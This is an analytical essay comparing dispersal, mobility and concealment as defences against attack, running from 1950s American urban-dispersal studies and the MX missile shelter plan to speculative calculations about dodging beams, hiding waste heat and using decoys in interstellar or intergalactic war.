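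To compare shelters with dispersal, Abt divided a city into rings around a five-megaton surface explosion. Within about three miles, Abt expected few survivors even in blast shelters, because fire, radiation and rubble would kill people who survived the blast. Between three and five miles, about 40% of people with only fallout shelters would die. Blast shelters there might initially save close to 100,000 people in each large city, but perhaps half of them would die later. From five to nine miles, ordinary basements would protect most people from the blast, and the main dangers would be fallout and firestorms (fires so large that they use up the air around them). Parks and open land between buildings would make firestorms much less likely.

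Abt then compared the costs of shelter and dispersal. He guessed that a blast shelter for 1,000 families might cost $100 million, or $100,000 a family. For the same money, the government could give 100 large employers $1 million each in tax relief to move out of the city centre, and about 100,000 families might follow their jobs, at a cost of $1,000 a family.

Those figures don't support a strong conclusion. Hitch and Capron had put ordinary communal blast shelters at about $150 a person, or $600 for a family of four, which is less than Abt's tax relief. The two prices are for different levels of protection, however. Abt had much stronger shelters in mind, and Hitch and Capron thought the cheap kind would cut deaths from a 25-megaton bomb by less than 10%. Abt's $1,000 also covers only the government's share of the cost of dispersal. It excludes what companies and families would pay for new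 buildings, on the grounds that they would put up most of them anyway as old ones wore out. Abt also assumed that a tax break would move an entire workforce.

Abt accepted that dispersal makes active defence harder. A defender with interceptors would like people to live on a few small, dense islands that its firepower could cover. Spreading the same people over a wider area without making them less vulnerable to blast gives the defender more ground to protect. Blast shelters make active defence easier, because the defence can then tolerate near misses. Abt still chose dispersal, having concluded that no defence could reliably stop missiles. Hitch and Capron had noticed the same conflict but regarded the two measures as complements, because dispersal raises the number of bombs an attacker must deliver and active defence lowers the number that arrive.

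### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement arises because the studies addressed different questions. Hitch and Capron estimated the cost of a complete rebuilding within about a decade. Abt proposed putting new homes and factories in outlying towns while the old centres gradually thinned out, and expected peacetime benefits such as less congestion. Hitch and Capron also advised the government to stop resisting the drift to the suburbs and even to encourage it, but they thought it would give only modest protection in ten years.

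Hitch and Capron also differed from Abt in their assumptions about the attacker. They assumed the Soviet Union would answer dispersal with more bombs. In the cost comparison, Abt assumed that arms control would limit an attack to a few hundred missiles, so each new town would remain an extra target that the attacker might not have enough missiles to hit. Without such a limit, Abt's argument faces the earlier objection about cheap bombs. Hitch and Capron also cared a great deal about whether industry could support a long war, while Abt mainly counted survivors.

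Abt was also less confident about very large bombs than the main finding suggests. Moderate dispersal alone would be "futile" against a 100-megaton bomb, which Abt expected to cause heavy blast damage out to 25 miles and severe fires out to 50. Dispersing people very widely would sacrifice most of what makes cities worth having, without clearly protecting them from an attacker who bombed whole regions in a pattern. Abt therefore concluded by recommending limited dispersal together with hardened local shelters. Abt gave only a weak yes to the question of whether cities could survive such an attack, and expected many readers to take it as a no.

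### What the government did

In *War against the Center* (2001), the historian Peter Galison traces American dispersal policy to the bombing of Germany. German officials scattered their aircraft factories among hundreds of sites, and airframe production rose during 1944 despite the raids. By that August they had moved half of the ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt. After the war, American analysts who studied the bombing began to see their own cities as targets. They also found limits to dispersal. Germany could not disperse its power stations, and only two plants made the tetraethyl lead that its aviation fuel required.

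President Truman announced a national policy of industrial dispersal in August 1951, covering only new factories. A new plant was supposed to stand 10 to 20 miles from any dense or heavily industrial district, but within the same regional market, so that no region would lose industry to another. Local officials drew the danger zones using census figures and transparent circles that represented the area an atomic bomb would destroy. Companies that complied could write off their buildings faster for tax, and had a better chance of getting loans and defence contracts.

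By June 1955, projects worth $30 billion had qualified for the tax relief, according to Galison. That is a large sum compared with the $200 billion of the 1946 plan, but companies mostly wanted to make these investments anyway. Dispersing existing industry remained expensive. Admiral Ben Moreell, who ran a large steel company, warned that ten hydrogen bombs could destroy three-quarters of the country's steelmaking capacity, and Galison reports an estimate of about $10 billion to disperse a quarter of that capacity.

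Defence was also an argument for the interstate highways, which Congress funded in 1956. President Eisenhower had complained that existing roads could not meet the demands of an atomic war, and planners hoped that ring roads would draw people and industry out of the centres. The suburbs also grew because returning soldiers needed homes, and because land prices, racial tension and access to transport led people to move outward. In Galison's account, fear of attack gave this movement a patriotic purpose and some public money, but he does not claim that the bomb created the suburbs. Nobody has separated the effect of that fear from the other causes. Most of the new suburbs lacked the open gaps that Wirth had considered essential.

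The American experience suggests that a society may be able to afford partial dispersal even if it cannot afford to move everyone. A government that steers new construction to other sites pays only the difference in cost between sites, rather than the cost of replacing everything in a city. But this method is slow. If a city replaced 2% of its buildings each year, half the old ones would still be standing after 34 years.

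### The race between spacing and yield

Weapons can change much faster than that. In air, the distance at which a bomb causes a given level of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, so doubling the distance takes eight times the yield. Even so, the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons, and only nine years later, in 1954, the United States tested a bomb a thousand times as powerful, which would cause the same damage at ten times the distance.

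Teller, who had helped write the 1946 plan, warned that it was unsound to plan only for existing types of bomb because future ones might easily be far more powerful, according to Time's *The New Improved Attack*. If builders had started the ten-year plan when it came out, they would have been about two-thirds of the way through it when the first hydrogen bomb exploded in November 1952. The 1951 policy was 15 months old by then.

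The contiguous United States covers about three million square miles. Because dispersed communities must be more than twice the lethal radius apart, each increase in that radius reduces the number that can fit on a square grid:

| Bomb and type of damage | Radius | Spacing needed | Communities that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima bomb, everything pulverized | 1.25 miles | 2.5 miles | 480,000 |
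| 25 megatons, all housing collapsed | 7 miles | 14 miles | 15,000 |
| 100 megatons, heavy blast damage | 25 miles | 50 miles | 1,200 |

The comparison is rough because the radii come from Farrell, Hitch and Capron, and Abt, who did not all measure the same kind of damage. For example, scaling Farrell's radius up to 25 megatons would give about 15 miles, twice the RAND figure. Even so, the last row suggests that Abt's 2,000 communities, which were meant to save half the population from 1,000 missiles, would not fit in the country if each missile carried 100 megatons. Even the tightest arrangement, a triangular pattern, would hold only about 1,400.

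The unsigned Chicago memorandum is still fairly sound by comparison. Its 6,600 towns would have been about 21 miles apart. The 1954 bomb, if it exploded halfway between two of them, could have destroyed both by Farrell's measure, as the author feared, but not by Hitch and Capron's.

### How far the comparison reaches into space

Planners in the 1950s ran out of room to disperse American cities, but settlers in space would have far more. If the 800,000 habitats in the earlier example were spread between the orbits of Earth and Mars, a nuclear explosion halfway between two of them would need a yield of about 50,000 megatons to cause heat damage to exposed surfaces on both. That is a thousand times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. Defenders can't rely entirely on this margin, since yields grew by the same factor between 1945 and 1954. The damage radius also grows faster with yield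 in space, where an attacker can double it with four times the yield instead of eight. Settlers could respond by moving farther apart.

Dispersing space habitats would also avoid much of the expense of dispersing cities. The 1946 plans required people to abandon homes and factories already in use, whereas builders of new habitats could choose their spacing from the start, much as the 1951 policy did with new factories. That advantage applies only to people who already live in space or were going to move there. To disperse, the billions of people on Earth would have to leave nearly everything behind, as under the 1946 plans, and move vastly farther.

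Hitch and Capron's point about changing targets applies more directly to habitats. An attacker facing widely spaced habitats could target the few shipyards or fuel plants they all used, just as a bomber could attack steelworks instead of dispersed towns. Their objection about cheap bombs may also apply, depending on how easily the attacker can find and hit each target. A Soviet planner could rely on an American town's mapped position for decades, but a habitat with engines could move.

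## Mobility: hitting a target that has moved since it was seen

How much a habitat gains by moving depends on how old the attacker's information is when the shot arrives. Light from the habitat takes L/c to reach an attacker at distance L, where c is the speed of light, and a beam fired back takes just as long, so the information is at least 2L/c old when the beam arrives. For an unguided projectile travelling at speed v, this lag is longer, L/c + L/v. If the habitat changes its velocity just after the light leaves, its distance from the expected position will be the change in velocity multiplied by the lag.

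If a habitat 1 kilometre across is one light-hour from the attacker, somewhat farther than Jupiter is from the Sun, the lag is two hours, or 7,200 seconds. A random velocity change of 1 metre per second every two hours can then put the habitat 7.2 kilometres from its expected position. Only sideways movement helps, because a beam would still hit a habitat that had moved directly towards or away from the attacker. The habitat could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 7.2 kilometres, and a beam as wide as the habitat would need about 200 aim points to cover that circle, since (7.2/0.5)² is 207.

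These small changes add up to about 4.4 kilometres per second in a year. With an engine that expels propellant at 30 kilometres per second, as today's ion engines do, the habitat would use about 14% of its mass in the first year. A fusion engine with an exhaust speed of 1,000 kilometres per second would use less than half a percent, but nobody has built one.

The figure of 200 also assumes that the attacker doesn't know when the next course change is coming. If the changes come regularly every two hours, the attacker can wait to see one, fire at once, and hit the habitat just as the next is due. The attacker would have about eight minutes to measure the new course, because a habitat drifting at 1 metre per second takes that long to move half its own width. The habitat therefore has to change course more often than the lag, but frequent random changes partly cancel out. If it used the same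 4.4 kilometres per second a year to make a small change every ten minutes, a beam aimed at its expected position would hit about one time in four. Reducing that to one in 200 would take about 34 kilometres per second a year, and with ion engines the habitat would lose two-thirds of its mass.

### Dodging at different distances

Dodging becomes much cheaper as the attacker gets farther away:

| Distance of the attacker | Lag for a beam | Shift from a change of 1 metre per second |
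|---|---|---|
| The Moon's distance from Earth | 2.6 seconds | 2.6 metres |
| Half the distance from Earth to the Sun | 8 minutes | 500 metres |
| One light-hour | 2 hours | 7.2 kilometres |
| Ten light-years | 20 years | 630,000 kilometres |
| 200 light-years | 400 years | 13 million kilometres |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 160 billion kilometres |

Dodging is useless at lunar distance. To move half a kilometre in 2.6 seconds, the habitat would have to accelerate at about 15 times Earth's gravity, which a structure that size would probably not survive.

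The larger shifts apply to a habitat in open space. After a small change in velocity, a habitat orbiting a star stays close to its original orbit and mostly runs ahead of or falls behind its expected position. Over a 20-year lag, a change of 1 metre per second at Earth's distance from the Sun could move it up to 1.9 million kilometres along its orbit, but only some tens of thousands of kilometres to either side. The attacker would have to search a long, thin band, which is smaller than the circle the table implies.

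Long lags also make the attacker's target list out of date. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, estimates that even if a million civilizations shared our galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart, and an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old by the time its attack arrived. In that time the defenders could build habitats the attacker had never seen. Korhonen regards knowing what to attack as the attacker's main problem.

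A planet is too heavy to dodge an attack. To shift Earth by its own radius during a 20-year lag, people would have to throw roughly a million billion tonnes of rock off it at 30 kilometres per second. That would take about a thousand times the energy of the Chicxulub impact, and an attacker could still hit Earth by slightly widening the beam.

If Earth is left alone, its position can be predicted for longer than any lag in the table. Laskar's *Is the Solar System stable?* (2012) found that an error of 15 metres in Earth's position grows to only about 150 metres in 10 million years, but to 150 million kilometres in 100 million years. *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate* (2024) puts the limit of prediction at about 60 million years when encounters between large asteroids are included, and considers how stars passing near the Sun add to the uncertainty.

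### A war between two galaxies

Millidge's 2025 war game is a near-extreme case of light lag, in which an attacker in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, fights a defender in the Milky Way. Each side controls every star in its own galaxy, their resources are about equal, and nothing travels faster than light. The attacker maps the Milky Way for millions of years, then strikes with beams and with projectiles launched early enough to arrive at the same time. It can't see what its beams have done until five million years after firing them, so it keeps firing in the meantime. Ships that could occupy territory come last, because they have to brake on arrival and their exhaust would reveal them for thousands of years.

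Millidge expects the beams to destroy, without warning, whatever the defender has built around stars or the black hole at the galaxy's centre. A cautious defender would therefore take the hydrogen out of its stars and share it among billions of habitats that change course at random every few thousand years. Wiblin's 2026 account, which keeps the same weapons and conclusion, quotes Millidge's remark that attacking such a civilization would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". Both argue that beams widened to catch more habitats would be too weak to do much harm.

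This kind of dodging takes very little fuel. A habitat that changed its velocity by 1 metre per second every thousand years would make changes totalling only 5 kilometres per second over the five-million-year lag. Ignoring gravity, it would typically be about 0.7 light-years from its expected position by the end.

Even the war game's fixed targets move, some less predictably than others. *The Search for Directed Intelligence* (2016) explains that an attacker has to aim ahead of a star because it may move by more than the width of a narrow beam while the light travels. In *Punctuated chaos and the unpredictability of the Galactic center S-star orbital evolution*, Portegies Zwart (2023) studied 27 stars near the galaxy's central black hole and found that small errors in their orbits nearly triple about every 462 years, so nobody could compute their positions five million years ahead. The black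 hole itself stays put, and anything built close beside it would still be an easy target.

Millidge also suggests sheltering some habitats behind a black hole. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's essay, objects that the hole's gravity bends passing light inwards and concentrates it on the far side. That seems right except very close behind the hole, and Millidge concedes that the protected regions would be small.

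### How narrow a beam can be

Millidge's treatment of beams is less reliable than the argument about lag. The essay proposes transmitters thousands of kilometres across that would focus on a spot a few hundred kilometres in size. But every beam spreads out as it travels, however good its optics, an effect called diffraction. For a circular transmitter of diameter D and light of wavelength λ, the radius of the spot at distance L is

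r = 1.22 × λL / D

The factor of 1.22 applies to circular transmitters, and *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016) omits it for square ones. At a wavelength of one micrometre and a distance of 2.5 million light-years, a transmitter 1,000 kilometres across would make a spot about 29 million kilometres in radius. That is about a fifth of the distance from Earth to the Sun, or 0.2 astronomical units (AU).

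A spot that wide would waste nearly all of the beam's power. Millidge's 10³⁵-watt beam could blow Earth apart in about two milliseconds if all of it hit. With a spot of 0.2 AU, Earth would catch one part in 20 million, and blowing the planet apart would take about half a day. The beam would still kill everyone almost instantly, because Earth would receive the energy of the Chicxulub impact in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

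*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* makes the opposite error. It uses the same formula but puts the transmitter Millidge would need at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres across. For a spot 300 kilometres in radius, the formula gives about 10¹¹ metres, or 96 million kilometres, so its figure is at least a thousand times too large. The transmitter would have to be about 4.5 million kilometres across for a spot the size of Earth, and about 190 AU across for a spot 1 kilometre in radius.

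A transmitter on any of these scales would presumably consist of many separate lasers, with gaps between them that worsen the focus. *Phased-Array Laser Power Beaming from Cislunar Space to the Lunar Surface* (2025) compares designs for sending power to the Moon from 1,000 kilometres away. Dense arrays one or two metres across make spots 0.4 to 1 metre in radius. Sparse arrays 5 to 20 metres across make spots 0.5 to 2.7 metres in radius, so the extra width doesn't sharpen the beam.

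Another objection in the critique is that lasers scattered across a galaxy could not coordinate in time. They could not react quickly, since orders might take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, but they could follow a timetable. Separate beams can overlap on one target, so the lasers would not have to act as a single transmitter.

### Covering every possible position

An attacker who doesn't know a habitat's position wants a wide beam anyway, so diffraction matters less than the critique suggests. Power limits area fire. Suppose that 10⁷ watts per square metre is lethal. This is about 7,000 times as strong as sunlight at Earth, and would heat a dark metal plate to around 3,600 kelvin, twice the melting point of iron. In 100 seconds it would deliver enough energy to melt through ten centimetres of steel. A beam of P watts can produce that intensity over a circle of radius √(P / (π × 10⁷))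 metres.

The most powerful lasers that engineers have proposed could cover only a small area. *Minimum Safe Distances for DE-STAR Space Lasers* (Hibberd, 2024) examines how far from Earth solar-powered arrays designed to deflect asteroids and push spacecraft should be kept for safety. A square array 10 kilometres on each side would produce 70 gigawatts near Earth, and would have to stay at least 30 to 40 AU away to keep its beam below 100 watts per square metre at Earth. At the lethal level, its range would be only about 3.2 AU, with a spot 47 metres in radius. A habitat that changed its velocity by 1 metre per second would move just over 3 kilometres from its expected position during the lag at that distance.

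An attacker that could use a star could do far more. In the table, the spacing needed is again twice the radius that one shot covers. The last column gives the radius of the largest region the attacker could finish sweeping in a century if it kept its beam on each patch of sky for 100 seconds.

| Attacker's power | Radius covered at once | Spacing needed | Region swept in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
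| 70 gigawatts | 47 metres | about 100 metres | 265 kilometres |
| One star like the Sun | 3.5 million kilometres | 7 million kilometres | 130 AU |
| 10³⁵ watts | 380 AU | 750 AU | 34 light-years |
| 10³⁷ watts | 3,800 AU | 7,500 AU | 335 light-years |

Spacing habitats apart protects them only if they are spread across the line of fire. A beam from Andromeda would hardly widen over a few thousand light-years, so it could go on to destroy other habitats far behind its first target.

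These figures imply that habitats sharing a star are vulnerable. The 800,000 habitats in the earlier example, spread between the orbits of Earth and Mars, are about 340,000 kilometres apart. A beam carrying the full output of another star would cover about 330 of them at once and could sweep the whole region in less than three days. The sweep would take nearly 30 billion times as much energy as delivering one megaton to each habitat, but the attacker would not need to know where any habitat was. Dodging within the region would not help. A habitat that had moved 630,000 kilometres during the lag for an attacker ten light-years away would still be well inside the beam. To make the sweep last a century, the habitats would have to spread over a disc 130 AU in radius, more than four times Neptune's distance from the Sun.

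Millidge gives the defender a slight advantage when the two sides are at neighbouring stars. That therefore looks too optimistic for habitats no farther out than the planets, at least if the attacker can turn most of its star's output into a beam.

Millidge's conclusion holds up better between galaxies. An attacker with 10³⁵ watts could kill everyone within 380 AU of a star in one shot, but neighbouring stars are usually several light-years apart. Sweeping the entire disc of the Milky Way, which is roughly 100,000 light-years across, would take about 220 million years.

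However, a galaxy can provide more than 10³⁵ watts. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, estimate that a civilization using its whole galaxy would have about 10³⁷ watts, which would cut the sweep to 2.2 million years. Millidge expects such a war to last millions of years and perhaps billions, so the attacker might have time to sweep the disc more than once. Some habitats would survive by drifting into areas the beam had already passed, and settlers could rebuild there. Even so, the fog is considerably less safe than Millidge and Wiblin suggest.

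### Projectiles that steer towards their target

A projectile with sensors and engines can update its target's position in flight. In the war game, projectiles choose their targets during the last 10,000 to 100,000 years of flight and correct their course until they hit. The lag shrinks as they approach. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, it is about two hours when the target is one light-hour away and about two seconds when the target is one light-second away, which is too short for any habitat to move out of the way.

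Very fast projectiles are harder to steer. Reiss and Feng show that if a craft's engines accelerate it sideways at a rate a, as measured on board, then after a time t it will have shifted by

at² / 2γ²

where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At nine-tenths of the speed of light γ is 2.3, so the projectile has to accelerate about five times as hard as the habitat to follow its movements. At 99% of the speed of light it has to accelerate about 50 times as hard. Reiss and Feng's own example is a crewed vessel with a γ of 10,000, which could move sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres in a year if it accelerated at about Earth's gravity.

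In return, the attacker gains surprise. Suppose the defenders first detect a projectile by light that left it when it was one light-hour away. At 90% of the speed of light, the projectile will hit less than seven minutes after they see it, and at 99%, it will hit after 36 seconds.

A projectile needs much less propellant to follow a habitat than the habitat needs to dodge. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the projectile has to change its velocity by 2.3 metres per second for every metre per second the habitat changes, but it can be far lighter. If it weighs a tonne and the habitat weighs a million tonnes, the habitat needs more than 400,000 times as much propellant with the same type of engine. Dodging still makes an attack more expensive, because the attacker has to pay for guidance instead of relying on cheap unguided shots.

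Light unguided projectiles might miss even a planet. Hoang and Loeb (2017), in *Electromagnetic forces on a relativistic spacecraft in the interstellar medium*, calculated that a one-gram craft sent to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, at a fifth of the speed of light would drift about 0.1 AU (15 million kilometres) off course. Collisions with gas would give it an electric charge, and magnetic fields between the stars would then deflect it. Drag from the gas would also delay it by about two hours, in which a planet moving as fast as Earth would travel more than 200,000 kilometres. The attacker could not allow for the drag exactly, because the density of the gas varies by several orders of magnitude between regions, according to *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026). A heavier projectile would drift less, but Hoang and Loeb conclude that a craft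 like theirs would need thrusters to correct its course.

The guidance system also has to survive the journey. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) finds that the larger dust grains do most of the damage to such craft, and that a craft's electric charge would not deflect them. Hoang and Loeb think a few millimetres of graphite or a similarly strong material would limit the damage. A homing projectile would still have to expose its sensors beyond the shield to see its target.

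By Korhonen's rough estimate, a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect the heat of a large interstellar probe 10 to 20 AU away. A probe approaching at 12% of the speed of light would then be 12 to 24 hours from impact. If a habitat changed its velocity by 1 metre per second, after 12 hours it would be 43 kilometres from its predicted position, which a working guidance system could easily correct for. The defenders would do better to spend those hours trying to blind the probe or push it off course.

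## Concealment: waste heat, known orbits and decoys

In a 2017 essay, Millidge argued that survival in a space war would depend on manoeuvrability and stealth. Crews would paint their habitats black, use little energy, radiate their heat away from the enemy and try to pass for ordinary asteroids. Millidge expected groups far from the Sun to have a great advantage, with an enormous volume to hide in, and even imagined them extracting tribute from the richer settlements closer in. But a warm object is also easier to recognize far from the Sun, which Millidge didn't take into account.

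### Why a habitat glows

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. In a vacuum the only practical way to get rid of it for long is to radiate it, mostly as infrared light. A habitat that radiated less than it used would warm up until the two were equal. A black surface of area A at absolute temperature T radiates

P = σAT⁴

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

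Ten thousand people using 10 kilowatts each, about four times today's world average, give off 100 megawatts of heat. Shedding it takes about 0.22 square kilometres of radiator at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, and 16 times as much at 150 kelvin. The cooler radiators emit the same total heat, but their glow peaks at a wavelength of about 19 micrometres instead of about 10. A telescope has to be cold to detect that glow, or its own heat will mask the signal.

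Suppose these people live inside a dark asteroid 1 kilometre across and spread their heat evenly over its surface. Sunlight also heats the rock, in inverse proportion to the square of its distance from the Sun.

| Distance from the Sun | Sunlight absorbed | Temperature when empty | Temperature with 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AU (Earth) | 1.1 gigawatts | 278 K | 285 K |
| 2.7 AU (asteroid belt) | 150 megawatts | 169 K | 193 K |
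| 30 AU (Neptune) | 1.2 megawatts | 51 K | 154 K |
| 1,000 AU | 1.1 kilowatts | 9 K | 154 K |

At Earth's distance from the Sun, the inhabitants' waste heat adds about a tenth to the heat the rock gives off from sunlight, and an astronomer could easily attribute the excess to the rock's shape, spin or surface. At Neptune's distance, the waste heat is more than 80 times the heat from sunlight, and no natural object of that size there should be nearly so warm.

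### How far away a telescope could see it

A habitat that looks unnatural may still be too faint to notice. WISE, a NASA satellite with a 40-centimetre telescope, mapped the whole sky in the infrared from 2010. At 22 micrometres it could detect sources down to about 6 millijanskys (a jansky is 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre per hertz). From near Earth, the inhabited rock at Neptune's distance would measure about 2 microjanskys, nearly 3,000 times too faint for WISE. The James Webb Space Telescope might just detect it if pointed at the right spot for hours, but its field of view is so small that searching the whole sky would take tens of thousands of years.

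Hiding from today's surveys would therefore be easy. An opponent who can attack habitats near Neptune could presumably build better telescopes, though. The sensitivity of a cold infrared telescope grows roughly with the square of its diameter, so one about 21 metres across could find the rock with exposures as short as those of WISE. The necessary diameter grows in proportion to distance. It would be about 700 metres for a habitat 1,000 AU away, 440 kilometres for one ten light-years away, and 110 million kilometres for one in the next large galaxy. (These figures ignore the background of other faint sources, which would make the search harder.)

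Millidge is partly right about the outer Solar System. A habitat farther out is fainter, but it has no warm rocks around it to disguise it. Reflected sunlight fades with roughly the fourth power of distance, while the inhabitants' own heat fades only with the square, so a habitat far from the Sun would be detected first by its heat.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* objects that dispersed habitats give off the same waste heat as concentrated ones. The total is the same, but an attacker who wants to aim at each habitat has to detect each one. The 800,000 habitats in the earlier example would together emit 80 terawatts, about one five-trillionth of the output of a Sun-like star.

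The objection is much stronger against a swarm that uses most of a star's light. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) describes a search for civilizations that use energy on the scale of stars or whole galaxies. The search assumes little beyond conservation of energy, the laws of thermodynamics and the absence of travel much faster than light. The paper cites earlier findings that the telescopes of the 1960s and 1970s could have detected a complete Dyson sphere several hundred parsecs (roughly a thousand light-years) away.

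### Ways to hide the heat

Using less power makes a habitat harder to detect, but only up to a point, because its inhabitants also give off heat. Ten thousand people emit about 1 megawatt even with every machine switched off. At Neptune's distance, that alone would nearly double the heat given off by a 1-kilometre rock and warm it from 51 to 59 kelvin, though the rock would still be much harder to see than with the machines running.

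The inhabitants could also choose a larger rock. A body 10 kilometres across absorbs a hundred times as much sunlight, so at Neptune's distance the full 100 megawatts would warm it by the same 8 kelvin. In the asteroid belt, the same habitat would add less than 1% to the heat given off by a 10-kilometre asteroid. But only roughly 10,000 asteroids are that size or larger. Hiding all 800,000 habitats in them would put 80 in each, which would raise a 10-kilometre asteroid's heat by more than half and expose 80 habitats to one strike.

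Millidge's main answer is directional radiators. A cold shield can block the view from one side, and mirrors can narrow the outgoing heat to a cone, but the opening has to grow as the cone narrows. A 300-kelvin radiator with an area of 0.22 square kilometres needs an opening of about 7 square kilometres to confine its heat to within 10 degrees of one direction. The heat then reaches less than 1% of the sky. This favours living far from the Sun, because from Neptune's distance the whole asteroid belt lies within about six degrees of the Sun and the inhabitants can point their heat the other way. An enemy would have to place telescopes beyond them, and would need at least 130 spread around the sky to be sure that one was inside the cone.

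A habitat could also hide its waste heat by melting ice. Deep inside a 10-kilometre ball of ice near Neptune, it could melt about 5 million tonnes a year instead of radiating heat into space. After a thousand years the water would fill a cavity about 2 kilometres across, still covered by nearly 4 kilometres of ice, which heat takes tens of thousands of years to pass through. Nobody has designed such a settlement, and it would need its own nuclear fuel. If it worked, observers with telescopes would see nothing unusual for many generations. It would also need no exposed radiators, which are a weak point of other buried habitats.

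### Known orbits and visible burns

Millidge was more worried that everybody would already know the habitats' orbits when a war began, because anyone with a good telescope can follow them in peacetime. A surprise attack could therefore hit most of an enemy's habitats in the first wave. Millidge expected every habitat to fire its engines at the outbreak of war to randomize its orbit, and then go dark. But the enemy could watch these burns and work out roughly where each habitat was going.

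A million-tonne habitat using ion engines with an exhaust speed of 30 kilometres per second would put 1.5 × 10¹³ joules into the exhaust to change its velocity by 1 metre per second. If the burn takes ten minutes, the jet's power is 25 gigawatts, 250 times what the inhabitants normally use. Most of that power goes into moving the gas, but even a small fraction emitted as light would show up against the habitat's usual glow.

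A crew can make a burn less visible by spreading it over a longer time. At 10 megawatts, the same change takes 17 days. A change of 100 metres per second takes nearly five years, so this helps only people who start well before the war.

The gain from a burn depends on how well the enemy measures it. If the enemy misses a change of 100 metres per second, the habitat could be more than 9 million kilometres along its orbit from its expected position after a year. If the enemy measures the change to within 1%, the error in the expected position shrinks to about 95,000 kilometres. A telescope that can still detect the habitat's heat can search that stretch of orbit and find the habitat again.

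Habitats that nobody knew about before the war would avoid this problem, and Millidge thought they would be a huge advantage. Building one in secret would be hard near the Sun, where there are many observers, and easier in the thinly settled outskirts. The inhabitants would have to keep their weapons somewhere else, because firing a projectile reveals where it came from.

### Two hundred missiles and 4,600 shelters

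Defenders who cannot hide a target can still surround it with false ones. The United States planned to do this around 1980, when it feared that accurate Soviet warheads could destroy its land-based missiles in their silos. According to DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, a technical history from a US defence information centre, the Carter administration planned to move 200 MX missiles, a new type then in development, at random among 4,600 hardened shelters in Nevada and Utah. The shelters would be about a mile apart, so that a single warhead could not destroy more than one shelter.

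Each missile had its own cluster of 23 shelters. An animation in the television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* explains the deception. A transporter would drive from shelter to shelter and leave the missile in one of them. The transporter would then pick up a "mass simulator" with the same weight and other properties as the missile, so that an observer could not tell which of the two it was carrying.

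An attacker who didn't know which shelters held missiles would need 4,600 warheads to hit every shelter once, while one who knew would need only 200. Secrecy therefore multiplied the number of warheads needed by 23, but an attacker who learned even part of the secret could undo much of that increase. A spy who narrowed each missile's location to three shelters would cut the number to 600. Medalia (1981), in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, a report for Congress, notes that an attacker would prefer to aim two warheads at each target because missiles sometimes fail, which would double each of these warhead counts.

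The plan also depended on how many warheads the Soviet Union built. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that advised Congress, discusses this at length in the chapter *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* of *MX Missile Basing* (1981). The United States had to keep building shelters until they outnumbered the Soviet warheads that threatened them, and the shelters gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to build more warheads. A treaty limit on warheads would have let American planners settle on a number of shelters and a budget. Soviet negotiators would have known this and could have demanded concessions on other weapons in return.

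Because of this dependence, nobody could predict the system's final size or cost. The GAO, Congress's auditor, warned in 1981 that the Soviet Union could build enough weapons to neutralize the system if no treaty prevented it. The United States could respond with more missiles, shelters or missile defences, but at considerable expense. Medalia judged that a smaller version, with 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters, would have very poor prospects in a determined attack unless elaborate defences protected it.

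The Office of Technology Assessment found five ways to base the missile that seemed feasible, but concluded that each had serious risks, high costs, important uncertainties or significant drawbacks. President Reagan, who had criticized the shelters during the 1980 election campaign, abandoned them in October 1981. The Soviet Union never tested the deception, so the case supports the reasoning about numbers more strongly than any claim that decoys would have worked.

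### What an inhabited decoy would have to imitate

Decoys can shift the cost advantage to the defender. In the earlier example, a habitat cost 1,000 units and an attacker spent 120 to find and destroy it, a cost-exchange ratio of 0.12. Suppose the defender surrounds each habitat with 22 convincing decoys, as in an MX cluster. The attacker now has to spend 120 units on each of 23 objects, or 2,760 in all. If decoys cost 20 units each, the defender has spent 1,440 and the ratio rises to 1.9. If they cost 200 each, it reaches only about 0.5. No number of decoys can bring the ratio above 1 in this example unless each costs less than 120 units.

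Near the Sun, a decoy can easily imitate a habitat's waste heat by absorbing sunlight. At Earth's distance, a black balloon about 300 metres across would absorb 100 megawatts and settle near room temperature. At Neptune's distance, it would absorb only a nine-hundredth as much, so to give off the same heat it would need a reactor that split about 40 kilograms of uranium a year, which is still far less than a habitat requires.

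Mass is harder to fake with a balloon. Pressure from sunlight would push a 100-tonne balloon of this size more than 1,000 kilometres off course in ten days, but would move a million-tonne habitat with the same cross-section only about 100 metres. Anyone tracking the two could soon tell them apart. The defender could attach each balloon to a million tonnes of rock, the equivalent of the MX mass simulator, but the decoy would then need as much propellant as a real habitat to copy its manoeuvres.

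A decoy would have to copy the inhabitants' behaviour too. Ships visit a real habitat, people send messages from it, and its heat output changes when they expand a factory or shut down a reactor. The MX missile transporter was meant to visit empty shelters as well as full ones, and supply ships would likewise have to visit decoys. The defender could reduce this work by keeping the real habitats' heat output steady and limiting visits to them.

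### Trading from a hidden place

Habitats could communicate fairly easily without revealing their positions. The Office of Technology Assessment studied this problem for the MX missile in *Command, Control, and Communications*, because a radio signal from an occupied shelter could have revealed that it held a missile. Some kinds of radio can be traced to their source, but a very narrow high-frequency beam is almost impossible to detect from outside the beam. A laser beam would be narrower still. From Neptune's distance, a one-metre laser transmitter at a wavelength of one micrometre would light up a circle about 11,000 kilometres across, slightly smaller than Earth.

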